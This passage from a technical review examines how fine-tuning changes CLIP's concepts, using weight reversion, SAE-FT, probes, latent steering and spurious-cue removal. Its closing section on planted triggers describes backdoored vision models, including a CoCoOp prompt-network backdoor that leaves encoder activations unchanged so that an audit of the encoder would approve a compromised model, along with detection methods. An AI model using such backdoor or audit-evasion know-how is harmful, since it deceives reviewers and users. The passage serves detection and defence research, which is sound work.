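Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the general problem with two logic gates. If an output needs both A and B (an AND gate), removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), removing one has no effect, and restoring one repairs the output. Their guide is about swapping activations, but the same reasoning applies to weights. The VO and MLP updates on Charts behave much like the OR gate.

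Accuracy can also miss a contribution, because it doesn't measure how far ahead the right class is. Reverting the VO updates on Charts reduced the right class's average lead over the best wrong class from 7.6 to 6.1, but changed hardly any answers. The lead shrank in all five settings. Cross-entropy loss, which also depends on confidence, did not clearly change on Charts or EuroSAT but rose in the other three.

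Liao and colleagues use the term operational redundancy for cases where two groups of updates each recover much of the gain and neither costs much to revert:

min(recovery of C₁, recovery of C₂) ≥ τ and max(necessity of C₁, necessity of C₂) ≤ ε

With ε set at 5 points, ViT-L/14 meets the second condition on Charts, EuroSAT and Flowers102 but not on Aircraft, and the smaller model doesn't meet it. The tuned Aircraft model gets only 74.3% right, so its top answer probably beats the runner-up narrowly on more images, and removing part of the update would then change more of its answers.

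The VO and MLP updates also fix many of the same mistakes. Of the chart images that base CLIP got wrong, 79% were corrected both by the VO updates alone and by the MLP updates alone. But each set corrects so many images that we would expect an overlap of about 77% even if the corrections were independent. On Aircraft, the updates had only 25% of corrections in common, 11 points more than independence would predict. Some images may just be easier to fix, and two models can get the same image right by using different visual features.

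### Whether the choice of weights matters

Liao and colleagues tested whether any large enough part of the weight updates would recover much of the improvement in loss. In each layer, they kept a random sixth of the attention and MLP weight updates, the same number as in the VO matrices, and measured how much of the improvement this recovered. They repeated this ten times per setting.

| Setting | VO weights alone (%) | Random subsets, average (%) |
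|---|---|---|
| Charts | 75 | 56 |
| Flowers102 | 63 | 34 |
| EuroSAT | 82 | 61 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 50 | 28 |
| Flowers102 (ViT-B/16) | 48 | 26 |

The VO weights recovered more of the improvement than any random subset did, so their recovery doesn't depend only on how many weights they include. Still, the random subsets recovered a surprisingly large share, from a quarter to three-fifths, even though keeping a random sixth of the entries is roughly like applying the whole update at one-sixth strength with added noise. The VO and random subsets had the same number of weights, but the total size of the changes they retained could differ.

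The QK matrices have as many weights as the VO matrices, so they provide another size-matched comparison, this time using whole matrices instead of random subsets. They recovered only 11–47% of the loss improvement, less than the random subsets in every setting. The MLP's larger recovery is harder to interpret because it has four times as many weights as the VO matrices.

Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, found a similar division in image generators. They tuned models trained on faces to produce animal faces or stylised portraits, then copied some of the tuned weights into the original models. Copying only the QK weights produced pictures closer to the original model's, while copying the VO and MLP weights produced pictures closer to the tuned model's.

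These tests don't show what each component could learn if trained alone. Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026) trained one type of component at a time in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* and found that attention and feed-forward layers adapted best. A component trained alone may learn what another component would have learned in joint training, so its result can differ from its recovery after joint training.

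### Removing the labelled directions

A whole VO matrix may recover much of the gain for reasons unrelated to the directions with readable labels. Liao and colleagues therefore started with the models that kept only the VO updates and removed the labelled directions. For a direction u of length one, the edit is

W_O ← (I − uuᵀ) W_O

which stops the head from writing anything along u. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the same heads.

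Removing the labelled directions did more damage than random removal in all five settings. The difference was 74% of the original accuracy gain on EuroSAT, 37% on Charts and 8–18% in the other three. Only EuroSAT met the criterion Liao and colleagues had set for a majority contribution, which required the edit to eliminate at least half of the recovery and do at least twice as much damage as random removal.

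This links the labels to behaviour, but not necessarily to the update, because the edit also removes whatever the pretrained head already wrote along u. On Charts, the tuned heads wrote about 28 times as strongly along the selected directions as the delta alone did, so most of what the edit removed was there before tuning. A closer control would remove unlabelled directions along which the pretrained head writes equally strongly.

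The labels were also poor guides to individual concepts. When Liao and colleagues removed 56 labelled directions from the fully tuned Charts model, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. But removing the directions labelled for one pattern, such as a double top, did not mainly hurt recognition of that pattern for any of the six patterns they could test.

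## Whether existing concepts are enough for the gains of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may create concepts that aren't needed for the gain in accuracy. A model could learn to detect siren lights, for example, even though it could have recognised fire trucks just as well by giving more weight to its existing concept of ladders. Evidence that fine-tuning changed a model's concepts therefore doesn't show that the gain depended on the change. A better test is to penalise or prevent new concepts during fine-tuning and measure how much of the gain remains.

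### How SAE-FT discourages new concepts

Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to fine-tune CLIP while keeping it close to the base model's dictionary. They first train a Top-16 autoencoder on the base model's embeddings of the training images, without using labels, and freeze it. During fine-tuning, each image goes through both a frozen copy of the base encoder and the encoder in training. The autoencoder converts the two embeddings, f⁰ and f*, into latent strengths h⁰ and h*. The loss is

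L = cross-entropy + λ [λ_res ‖Δf − W_dec Δh‖² + λ_add (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ) |h*ₖ|]

where Δf = f* − f⁰, Δh = h* − h⁰ and p is the number of latents. The value of mₖ is 1 if latent k was active on this image in the base model and 0 if it wasn't.

Each embedding equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus a residual e, so Δf − W_dec Δh in the first penalty is the change in e. The penalty keeps the part of the embedding that the dictionary can't reconstruct close to its original value, so most of the change in the embedding has to come from changes in the latents.

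The second penalty discourages latents from becoming active on images where they were inactive. Exactly 16 latents are active on every image, so each newly active latent displaces an old one. Strengthening or weakening the 16 already active latents therefore changes an embedding with the least penalty.

In the fire truck example, moving the embedding from (3, 1) to (2, 2) incurs no penalty, because red paint and ladder were both already active. Adding a siren signal in a direction that the dictionary doesn't cover incurs the first penalty. If the dictionary has a siren latent that was inactive on this photograph, activating it incurs the second penalty, even though the base model already had the concept. The second penalty makes SAE-FT stricter than necessary for testing whether existing concepts are enough.

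It is too lenient in another respect, because all the encoder's weights can change. The encoder could learn to detect sirens and signal them through the old ladder latent, and neither penalty would register the new concept. Good accuracy with SAE-FT therefore shows that a model needs few newly active latents or new directions, but the model may still need new information.

### Results on ImageNet

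CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet with SAE-FT, compared with 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger on four datasets that test ImageNet classes under distribution shifts, such as sketches and artistic renditions, where accuracy averaged 64.6% with SAE-FT and 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 |
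| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| L1 penalty on Δf | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 penalty on Δf | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

On the larger ViT-L/14, SAE-FT reached 86.5% on ImageNet and 76.0% under shift, against 84.7% and 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Discouraging new latents therefore didn't reduce accuracy relative to this baseline, but fine-tuning can achieve higher accuracy. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) reports 85.7% on ImageNet for a CLIP model of the same size, using a different training recipe. SAE-FT might also improve with that recipe, but until someone tries it, the last three percentage points could depend on changes that the penalties discourage.

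The same paper has evidence that much of the network can stay frozen. Training a single layer gave 83.9%, and training half the layers, presumably the later half, gave 85.6%. Frozen layers can't acquire new concepts, so the early layers seem to need almost no new ones for ImageNet.

Morelli and colleagues also measured how SAE-FT changed the latents. Feature overlap with base CLIP was 0.78 with SAE-FT and 0.67 with the L2 penalty. An overlap of 0.78 means that about 12 to 14 of the 16 latents active on a typical image stayed active, depending on how overlap is defined. The entropy of the active latents' strengths fell from 2.63 to 2.36, roughly equivalent to going from 14 equally strong latents to 11. The model thus kept most of its active latents but relied more heavily on a few of them.

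Those latents also matched the correct class better. Feature-task alignment, the average cosine between the active latents and the correct class vector, was 0.058 in base CLIP, 0.071 with the L2 penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT. The latents' directions were frozen, and the measure appears to use CLIP's original text embeddings as class vectors. If so, the rise must come from which latents were active and how strongly, not from remapping. The rise with the L2 penalty was nearly half as large as with SAE-FT, so Morelli and colleagues are wrong to say that the penalty doesn't allow reweighting.

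The main example is a photograph of a pirate ship that base CLIP classified as a schooner. The strongest latent for the image was one for schooners, followed by one for pirate ships. SAE-FT reversed their order and corrected the classification, while the schooner latent stayed active.

This is a clear case of reweighting, but it explains less than it seems to. The dictionary comes from ImageNet images, and both ships are ImageNet classes. When a latent corresponds so closely to a class, saying it became stronger nearly restates the new prediction. An example with latents for cannons or flags would reveal more about how the model tells the ships apart.

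It's also unclear how much of the 14.6-point gain on ImageNet required changing the encoder. SAE-FT trains a linear classifier along with the encoder and puts no penalty on the classifier, so some of the gain comes from remapping. Morelli and colleagues didn't include a linear probe on the frozen encoder in their comparison, which would have measured how much.

### How much the dictionary contributes

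The main objection to SAE-FT is that a much simpler penalty works almost as well. An L2 penalty on changes to the embedding, which uses no dictionary, gains 5.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift, compared with 5.5 for SAE-FT.

The remaining 0.1 is too small to attribute to the dictionary. SAE-FT's average varied by about 0.1 across three training runs, and the overall penalty strength λ has a larger effect. As λ rises from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy falls from 83.2% to 82.5% and average accuracy under shift rises from 64.3% to 64.7%.

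Results with the PCA penalty also suggest that most of the benefit comes from limiting drift. This penalty steers changes into the 16 directions along which base CLIP's embeddings vary most. There is no particular reason to expect those directions to match individual concepts, yet the PCA penalty works as well as the L2 penalty.

The success of the L2 penalty shows that a small movement of the embedding is enough for the gains of fine-tuning. But even a small movement can introduce a new concept, which weakens the case for concept reuse.

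The results also depend heavily on the choice of dictionary:

| Active latents | Dictionary size | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 81.8 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 82.4 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 2,048 (default) | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 81.6 | 62.4 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

All four alternatives do worse under shift than the L2 penalty. Morelli and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries leave out concepts and large dictionaries include redundant or badly learned ones. But they kept the penalty strengths they had tuned for the default dictionary, so poor tuning could explain some of the loss. Replacing the learned directions with random ones and retuning the penalty strengths would test whether the dictionary needs to contain real concepts.

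Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties on drift is marginal. They argue that its main advantage is control over which features change, which makes fine-tuning easier to interpret.

This is partly convincing, since fewer latents switch on or off with SAE-FT than with the L2 penalty. But the original dictionary fits the L2 model just as well (FVU of 0.23, against 0.25 for SAE-FT), so one can inspect either model with it. As for control, the second penalty treats all inactive latents alike. A more persuasive demonstration of control would put a heavy penalty on chosen latents, such as those for backgrounds, and check that the fine-tuned model relies on them less.

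### Tasks where CLIP starts out weak

ImageNet is a fairly easy test of whether existing concepts are enough, because CLIP already recognises most of its classes. Morelli and colleagues also used two harder datasets, iWildCam and FMoW. In iWildCam, the model has to identify the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the shifted test uses cameras absent from the training set. In FMoW, it has to identify the type of building or land use in satellite images, and the shifted test uses images from later years.

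The iWildCam scores in the table are macro F1 out of 100, which counts every species equally. The FMoW scores are accuracies, and those for the shifted test cover only the worst-performing region.

| Method | iWildCam | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW | FMoW, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| L2 penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
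| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

iWildCam provides the best evidence that the dictionary helps. SAE-FT beats the L2 penalty there by 1.5 points on the ordinary test and 3.4 on the shifted one, where the L2 penalty does worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues' explanation is that a weak base model has to change more. The L2 penalty opposes every change, whereas SAE-FT lets the active latents grow freely.

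That's plausible, but the same reasoning should apply to FMoW, where the two methods tie. SAE-FT's score on shifted iWildCam also had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, which makes the 3.4-point lead less certain.

The results on ImageNet and iWildCam don't show that existing concepts were enough. Morelli and colleagues report overlap and FVU only for ImageNet. On iWildCam, where the score rose from 8.7 to 49.6, many new latents may have become active despite the penalty, or the encoder may have put new information into old latents.

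### Probes on frozen encoders

Freezing the encoder is a cleaner test, because the embedding then can't gain any information. But a linear probe needs enough examples to find the information already in the embedding. With one training image per class, an ordinary probe on CLIP averages 45.8% over the eleven datasets that CoOp used, below the 65.3% that CLIP achieves with no training images.

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* deals with this by combining the images with the class name. In its simplest model, the images of a class scatter around a centre with variance σ², and the text embedding t is another estimate of that centre, with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n images with average x̄ is

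m̂ = (n x̄ + κt)/(n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The class name therefore counts as κ extra images. For CLIP, the best value of κ was about 4, so the name contributes 80% of the estimate with one image per class and 20% with 16 images. The probe is a logistic regression that uses class names both as extra examples and as its starting point, and penalises moving away from that point.

The paper compared this probe with low-rank updates to both of CLIP's encoders:

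| Images per class | Ordinary probe (%) | Probe with class names (%) | Low-rank updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| 8 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 83.1 |

The better probe scores 0.7 to 2.0 points below the low-rank updates and achieves 74–94% of their gain over zero-shot CLIP, so most of that gain requires no change to the image encoder. The rest may not require new visual concepts either, since low-rank updates also adapt the text encoder and can make existing information easier to learn from a few examples.

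On newer encoders, the gap mostly disappears. With SigLIP, the two methods were within a point of each other, and with the base-sized version of PE-Core, the probe did better with two or more images per class. The comparison may be a little unfair to low-rank updates, which kept the settings chosen for CLIP, while the probe's settings were tuned for each encoder. On PE-Core, low-rank updates did slightly worse with two images per class than with one, which suggests that the CLIP settings didn't suit that encoder.

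Sixteen images per class is also little data for learning a new visual concept, so this comparison favours methods that reuse old ones. With more data, fine-tuning may have a larger advantage. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes linear probes as generally less accurate than fine-tuning the whole network.

CLIP does lack some useful information. Adding features from DINOv3, another frozen encoder, raised the probe's accuracy with 16 images per class from 81.4% to 87.2%, about four points above low-rank updates to CLIP. So CLIP's existing concepts are enough for most of what low-rank updates gain here, but not for the best accuracy the images allow.

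Frozen features can also be enough outside classification. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) used low-rank updates to train models to report a geometric measurement from an image in text. With Gemma 3, the average error was 6.51°, against 6.59° for a probe on the frozen visual features. With a Qwen model, it was 7.45° against 7.28°. The updates seem to have taught the models to put into words what their visual features already contained, though the text answers included more large errors and explained less of the variance than the probes did.

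Distorted images are a possible exception. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that strong cropping and colour changes scatter a frozen model's embeddings of each class, which makes linear probes less accurate, and that low-rank updates bring each class's embeddings back together. The evidence for the regrouping is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, so it's hard to tell how much the updates changed.

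### Amplifying latents that are already active

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve CLIP without using labels or changing its weights. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, trains a Top-K autoencoder on the class token at the last layer. For each new image, it multiplies the active latents by γ, decodes them, and subtracts the original reconstruction. It then adds λ times the difference to the class token and restores the token's original length.

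With ViT-B/32, accuracy rose by 3.45 points on CIFAR-100, 0.93 on the bird dataset CUB-200 and 1.50 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gains with ViT-B/16 were 4.12, 1.08 and 1.84 points.

Although the method amplifies latents, it has little to do with individual concepts. Chatzoudis and colleagues show that it turns the class token z into

z + α(z − b) + α(ẑ − z), where α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is the autoencoder's offset, which is close to the average activation, and ẑ is the reconstruction of z. With a perfect autoencoder, the last term is zero and the method pushes each image away from the average. Ignoring the normalisation steps, this affects predictions in the same way as subtracting from each class's score a fixed amount proportional to how well the average image matches that class. The gain may therefore come largely from correcting CLIP's general preference for some classes. Subtracting the average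 directly would be a good test of this, but the comparisons don't include it.

The method can fail when the dictionary was learned from other images. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on those three datasets and six others. The table shows six of the nine results for ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Base CLIP (%) | Dictionary from the same dataset (%) | Shared dictionary (%) |
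|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.52 | 64.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 58.14 | 59.73 |
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 52.69 | 48.81 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 24.87 | 27.69 | 18.57 |
| SUN397 | 51.79 | 54.80 | 45.78 |
| EuroSAT | 31.61 | 34.65 | 30.76 |

The shared dictionary reconstructed birds very badly, with an FVU of about 1.93, even though its training set included them. The failures could be due to missing concepts or to using the wrong average, b. If b represents everyday photographs, pushing an aircraft image away from b strengthens the features all aircraft share, which doesn't help distinguish them.

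Choosing which latents to amplify improves accuracy much more. In one version, the researchers used DINOv2 to find similar training images, then strengthened the latents typical of the most common class among them and weakened the other latents. When they used those images' true labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.44 points.

That gain is weaker evidence about CLIP's concepts, because the true labels and DINOv2 both supply outside information. The same procedure without an autoencoder also gained 20.16 points. With a steering direction built from the test image's own class, accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 97.5%, but this reveals the correct class, as did the class-based masks that Lim and colleagues used.

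### Where existing concepts may run out

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, where CLIP can often achieve most of the gain from fine-tuning without new concepts. Unconstrained fine-tuning may still create them, since its loss function doesn't discourage this. On ImageNet, it moved the embeddings much further than SAE-FT did and was less accurate, so at least some of that movement was unnecessary.

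A harder test requires images whose important features CLIP never learned. Low zero-shot accuracy isn't enough to identify them, because on EuroSAT a linear probe could already separate the classes fairly well using CLIP's embeddings.

FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, is a better candidate for a case where existing concepts are not enough. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that probes on CLIP were unusually robust on CIFAR-10 but not on FMoW, and suggested that CLIP's web images included far less data relevant to satellite images. In tests with several pretrained models, Kumar and colleagues found that FMoW was the only one of six datasets where, on images like the training data, full fine-tuning beat both a linear probe and a method that trains a probe first and then fine-tunes.

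Sonar and microscope images would also be good tests, and so would tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling aircraft models apart. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* found that when images kept only their fine detail, a probe on CLIP retained 49% of its normal accuracy, compared with 65% for DINOv3. Adding DINOv3 to SigLIP improved accuracy on FGVC Aircraft by an average of 12.3 points.

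A simple next experiment on FMoW could be to train a linear probe on frozen CLIP, using all the images SAE-FT was trained on, to see how much of SAE-FT's 69.2% was already available. If the probe came close, existing concepts would be enough. If it fell far short at every layer, SAE-FT probably added new information despite its penalties.

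## Predicting and auditing the effects of fine-tuning

The hope that a single catalogue of CLIP's latents could help a reviewer check every adapted version rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adaptation changes predictions through latents that are already in the base model's dictionary.
2. The dictionary covers everything that matters to the adapted model's predictions.
3. The labels that researchers give the latents are accurate.
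4. Changing a latent changes the predictions in the way its label suggests.
5. A reviewer can therefore read off what an adapted model relies on, or even forecast it before training.

Whether known latents carry the change, and whether the base dictionary still fits, depends on the kind of adaptation:

| Adaptation | Works through known latents? | Does the base dictionary still fit? |
|---|---|---|
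| Linear probe, CoOp | Yes, except for what the dictionary leaves out | Yes, the activations are the same |
| MaPLe | Mostly, with EuroSAT a partial exception | Probably, but the check covered only ImageNet |
| Low-rank updates | Unclear | Less well as images become less like ImageNet |
| Full fine-tuning | Unclear | Not after ordinary training on ImageNet, but yes with a penalty on drift |

The accuracy of the labels depends more on the dictionary than on the adaptation. Klotz and colleagues found that a group of latents matches a human label better than any single latent does. They build each group by repeatedly adding the latent that best covers the images the group has missed. A reviewer who names latents one by one from their top images could therefore get many of the names wrong, even for the base model.

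The link between latents and predictions is also inconsistent. Joseph and colleagues raised 12,000 of CLIP's layer-11 latents to a very high strength, one at a time, and measured how this changed the match between images and a list of 5,000 words. Only 1,322 latents (11%) shifted the match towards a small set of words. Some of the others may work only in combination, or represent things that the list has no word for. In Liao and colleagues' study of fine-tuned CLIP, the labels were also poor guides to the effects of removing directions.

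A reviewer might want to forecast the effects of training, explain an existing model, or detect an unwanted change. Detection is harder than explanation in one respect, because the reviewer may not know what to look for.

### Forecasting before training

No published study appears to have forecast which latents fine-tuning would change in a vision encoder. The nearest attempt, *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), looks for likely shortcuts in the training images. In its example, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet are on beaches, so a model could learn to recognise the sand instead of the turtle.

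In one study, researchers trained an autoencoder on CLIP and sorted its latents for each class into those that are part of the class and those that are context. They first covered the part of the image where a latent fires and measured how much worse CLIP matched the image with the class name. Then they kept only that part and measured how much of the match remained. A latent counts as part of the class if covering its region weakens the match and the region alone preserves much of it, as with a latent for a turtle's shell. The rest are context, and those that are unusually strong in the class, such as one for beaches, count as possible biases.

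Choi and Lim tested this on datasets with known biases. They retrieved the ten test images that most strongly activated the suspected latents and measured the share that contained the biased attribute. That share was 100% on Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA, the same as for two earlier methods that train a classifier and study its mistakes. On NICO++, a harder dataset, it was 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the better of the earlier methods. A base dictionary can therefore reveal biases in a dataset without any training on the task.

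A model won't necessarily learn a bias in its training data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes an attempt to use the Waterbirds dataset to test whether dictionaries can isolate a misleading background. The researchers dropped the test because DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer didn't seem to pick up the correlation between background and bird type.

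Choi and Lim do have some evidence about trained models. They divided ImageNet test images by how strongly the class latents and the bias latents fired, then measured the accuracy of 34 models. Among images with strong class latents, the models were more accurate when the bias latents were also strong. This would be expected if the models rely on context, but images without the usual background may also be harder for other reasons. Because all 34 models learned from ImageNet, the comparison doesn't show whether the method can predict which of two models will rely on a shortcut.

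A direct test would write down a forecast for each class, fine-tune the model, and compare. One simple forecast comes from the first step of training a linear classifier. Ignoring the scaling of the vectors, this step changes how much latent j counts for class i by

Δ(dⱼ · wᵢ) = η Σₙ (tₙᵢ − pₙᵢ)(dⱼ · fₙ)

where fₙ is the embedding of training image n, tₙᵢ is 1 if the image belongs to class i and 0 if not, pₙᵢ is the predicted probability of that class, and η is the step size.

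Suppose an image of a fire truck has the embedding (3, 1), where the first coordinate represents red paint and the second represents a ladder, and the model gives it a 40% probability of being a fire truck. With η = 1, this image changes the fire truck vector by 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6), so the forecast is that the model will mainly learn to rely on red paint. If the training set also has a red pickup at (3, 0), and the model gives it the same 40% probability of being a fire truck, that image changes the vector by −0.4 × (3, 0) = (−1.2, 0). The total change is then (0.6, 0.6), and the forecast is that the model will learn to rely equally on paint and ladders.

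The experiment would fine-tune the encoder several times from different random seeds and score the forecast only on changes that recur across runs. It should also test the forecast against the model's behaviour. For example, if a turtle classifier is forecast to rely on sand, its accuracy should fall on turtles in open water. Including EuroSAT and FMoW would show whether forecasts get worse when CLIP performs poorly before fine-tuning.

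Two baselines would be important. One is a linear probe trained on the frozen embeddings, which takes little compute and directly shows how much each latent matters for each class. The other is a list of the latents that changed most when the same model was fine-tuned on unrelated datasets, because some latents may change regardless of the task. The correlation between changes in CoOp's word weights and its accuracy gains can't substitute for this experiment, because both come from already trained prompts.

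### Explaining a trained model

To explain an adapted model, a reviewer can train the dictionary on that model, which avoids a poor fit. Flovik (2025) did this in *SALVE* for a ResNet-18 classifier fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. One latent fired on tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and older, column-shaped petrol pumps.

To test whether the classifier used this latent, Flovik edited its final weights:

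w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ connects activation j to class i, cⱼ is the j-th number in the latent's direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the tower latent lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, and strengthening the latent raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik concludes that the model needs the tower latent to recognize some petrol pumps, whereas it can recognize churches from other features, such as stained glass.

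Overall accuracy would hide this sort of dependence. The evidence isn't quite specific to the latent, though, because the edit shrinks every weight on the activations that the latent uses, and other latents use those activations too. Suppressing towers also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik takes this as a sign that the model treats towers as evidence against chain saws. But the model could equally have been mistaking some chain saws for petrol pumps, and the edit lowered the scores for petrol pumps.

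For the simpler task of switching off a whole class, Flovik compared the method with ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models, and with subtracting the latent's direction while the model ran. Both alternatives worked about as well as the method. None of these experiments shows what fine-tuning changed, which would require a comparison with the pretrained model.

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to a dictionary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one linear classifier on a frozen model's embeddings and another on an autoencoder's latents for the same embeddings. Neither was consistently better:

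| Model | ImageNet, embeddings → latents (%) | ImageNet-A, hard photographs (%) | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Latents did worse on artistic renditions for all three models, so Olson and colleagues go too far in concluding that latents improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. The gains they did find may be partly due to size, because the classifier had eight times as many inputs when it used latents.

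For language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that probes on latents were no better than ordinary methods across more than 100 datasets. So if a reviewer suspects a particular concept and has labelled examples of it, a linear probe is the better first choice. A dictionary may still help the reviewer find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

### Spurious cues

Most attempts to remove a misleading cue with a dictionary use stock CLIP rather than an adapted model. Joseph and colleagues compared images with and without the cue, then zeroed the latents that fired more strongly when it was present.

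On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 22.4% to 24.6%. Allowing accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4% raised it to 36.6%. Suppressing individual neurons under the stricter rule did not change worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where hair colour can mislead CLIP about gender, suppressing latents raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the gain would be six photographs.

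The results were better for typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image misleads CLIP. On one of three benchmarks, the suppression raised accuracy from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. A learned token placed before the class name reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%, probably because they change different sides of the model, the token text and the suppression images.

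Other methods need no autoencoder. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the main directions in CLIP's embeddings and rotates them until each image uses only a few. Removing the background directions raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard dataset with spurious cues. Gentile and colleagues removed background directions from CLIP's weights. They had a language model rate the labels of all 4,096 candidate directions from 1 to 5, then removed every direction that scored at least 3. This makes a large search practical, but it misses any cue that a direction's label doesn't mention.

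*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) supports an even simpler treatment, which is to rescale the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance. Whitening needs no concept labels, and a dictionary-based correction should have to outperform it.

These experiments make it plausible that suppressing latents would also help after adaptation, but they don't show that it does. Fine-tuning could move the background concept to another direction, or make the classifier rely on a background cue that stock CLIP didn't use.

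### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) took pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in activations. They then removed the resulting direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream, using the same edit that Liao and colleagues applied to CLIP's attention heads. Across 33 models, the attack's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models gave the right answer for 64.7% of images with the trigger, up from 2.1% before the edit.

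This is strong evidence that one direction can control a backdoor. But Karayalçin and colleagues had to know the trigger to find the direction, and they don't present the method as a defence. A reviewer who has only clean images may never see the direction. The class token typically picked up the trigger over just two or three layers, so an autoencoder trained on class tokens from earlier layers would miss it.

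A backdoor in an adapted CLIP model can leave the image encoder unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied models adapted with CoCoOp, a variant of CoOp in which a small network uses each image's embedding to adjust the text prompt, so that each image gets its own class vectors. An attacker can train this network so that adding a barely visible pattern to an image moves the class vectors a lot, even though it moves the image embedding only slightly. One such attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

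An audit of the image encoder would miss this case. Both encoders are frozen, so the base and adapted models have identical activations on every image, including images with the trigger. Feature overlap would be 1 and FVU would be unchanged. A reviewer could correctly conclude that adaptation had created no visual concepts and still approve a compromised model.

Jindal and colleagues instead detect the backdoor from the model's behaviour. For each class, they use 1,000 unlabelled photographs to search for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated photographs to that class. The pattern may change no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. They flag the model if one class is much easier to reach than the others.

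The backdoor detection method correctly classified 47 of 50 models, of which ten were clean and 40 had backdoors. It raised one false alarm and missed two backdoors. AUROC is a better measure here, because calling every model backdoored would have been correct for 40 of the 50. The method's AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two earlier methods. It also worked without modification on CLIP models whose image encoders had been poisoned through full fine-tuning.

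Results were weakest on EuroSAT, where the right target class was identified in only two of four backdoored models. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to classes that are hard to tell apart and argue that nobody would attack such a weak model, although their EuroSAT models averaged 89% accuracy on the classes used for training. The small number of classes may also contribute. To be flagged, a class must score at least two standard deviations above the mean, and a single outlier among n classes can score at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above it. This limit is 3 for EuroSAT's ten classes and 7 for the 50 classes used with most other datasets.

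No published study appears to have used a sparse dictionary to find planted triggers in an adapted vision encoder. There is more work on language models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares latents in a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and selects those that change most, so it also starts from a known trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a crosscoder with an autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' activations.

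*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that dictionaries should help because a rare trigger may occupy a sparse direction that ordinary probes miss. That seems plausible if the dictionary's training data includes the trigger. Otherwise, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a latent for it.

### An audit procedure

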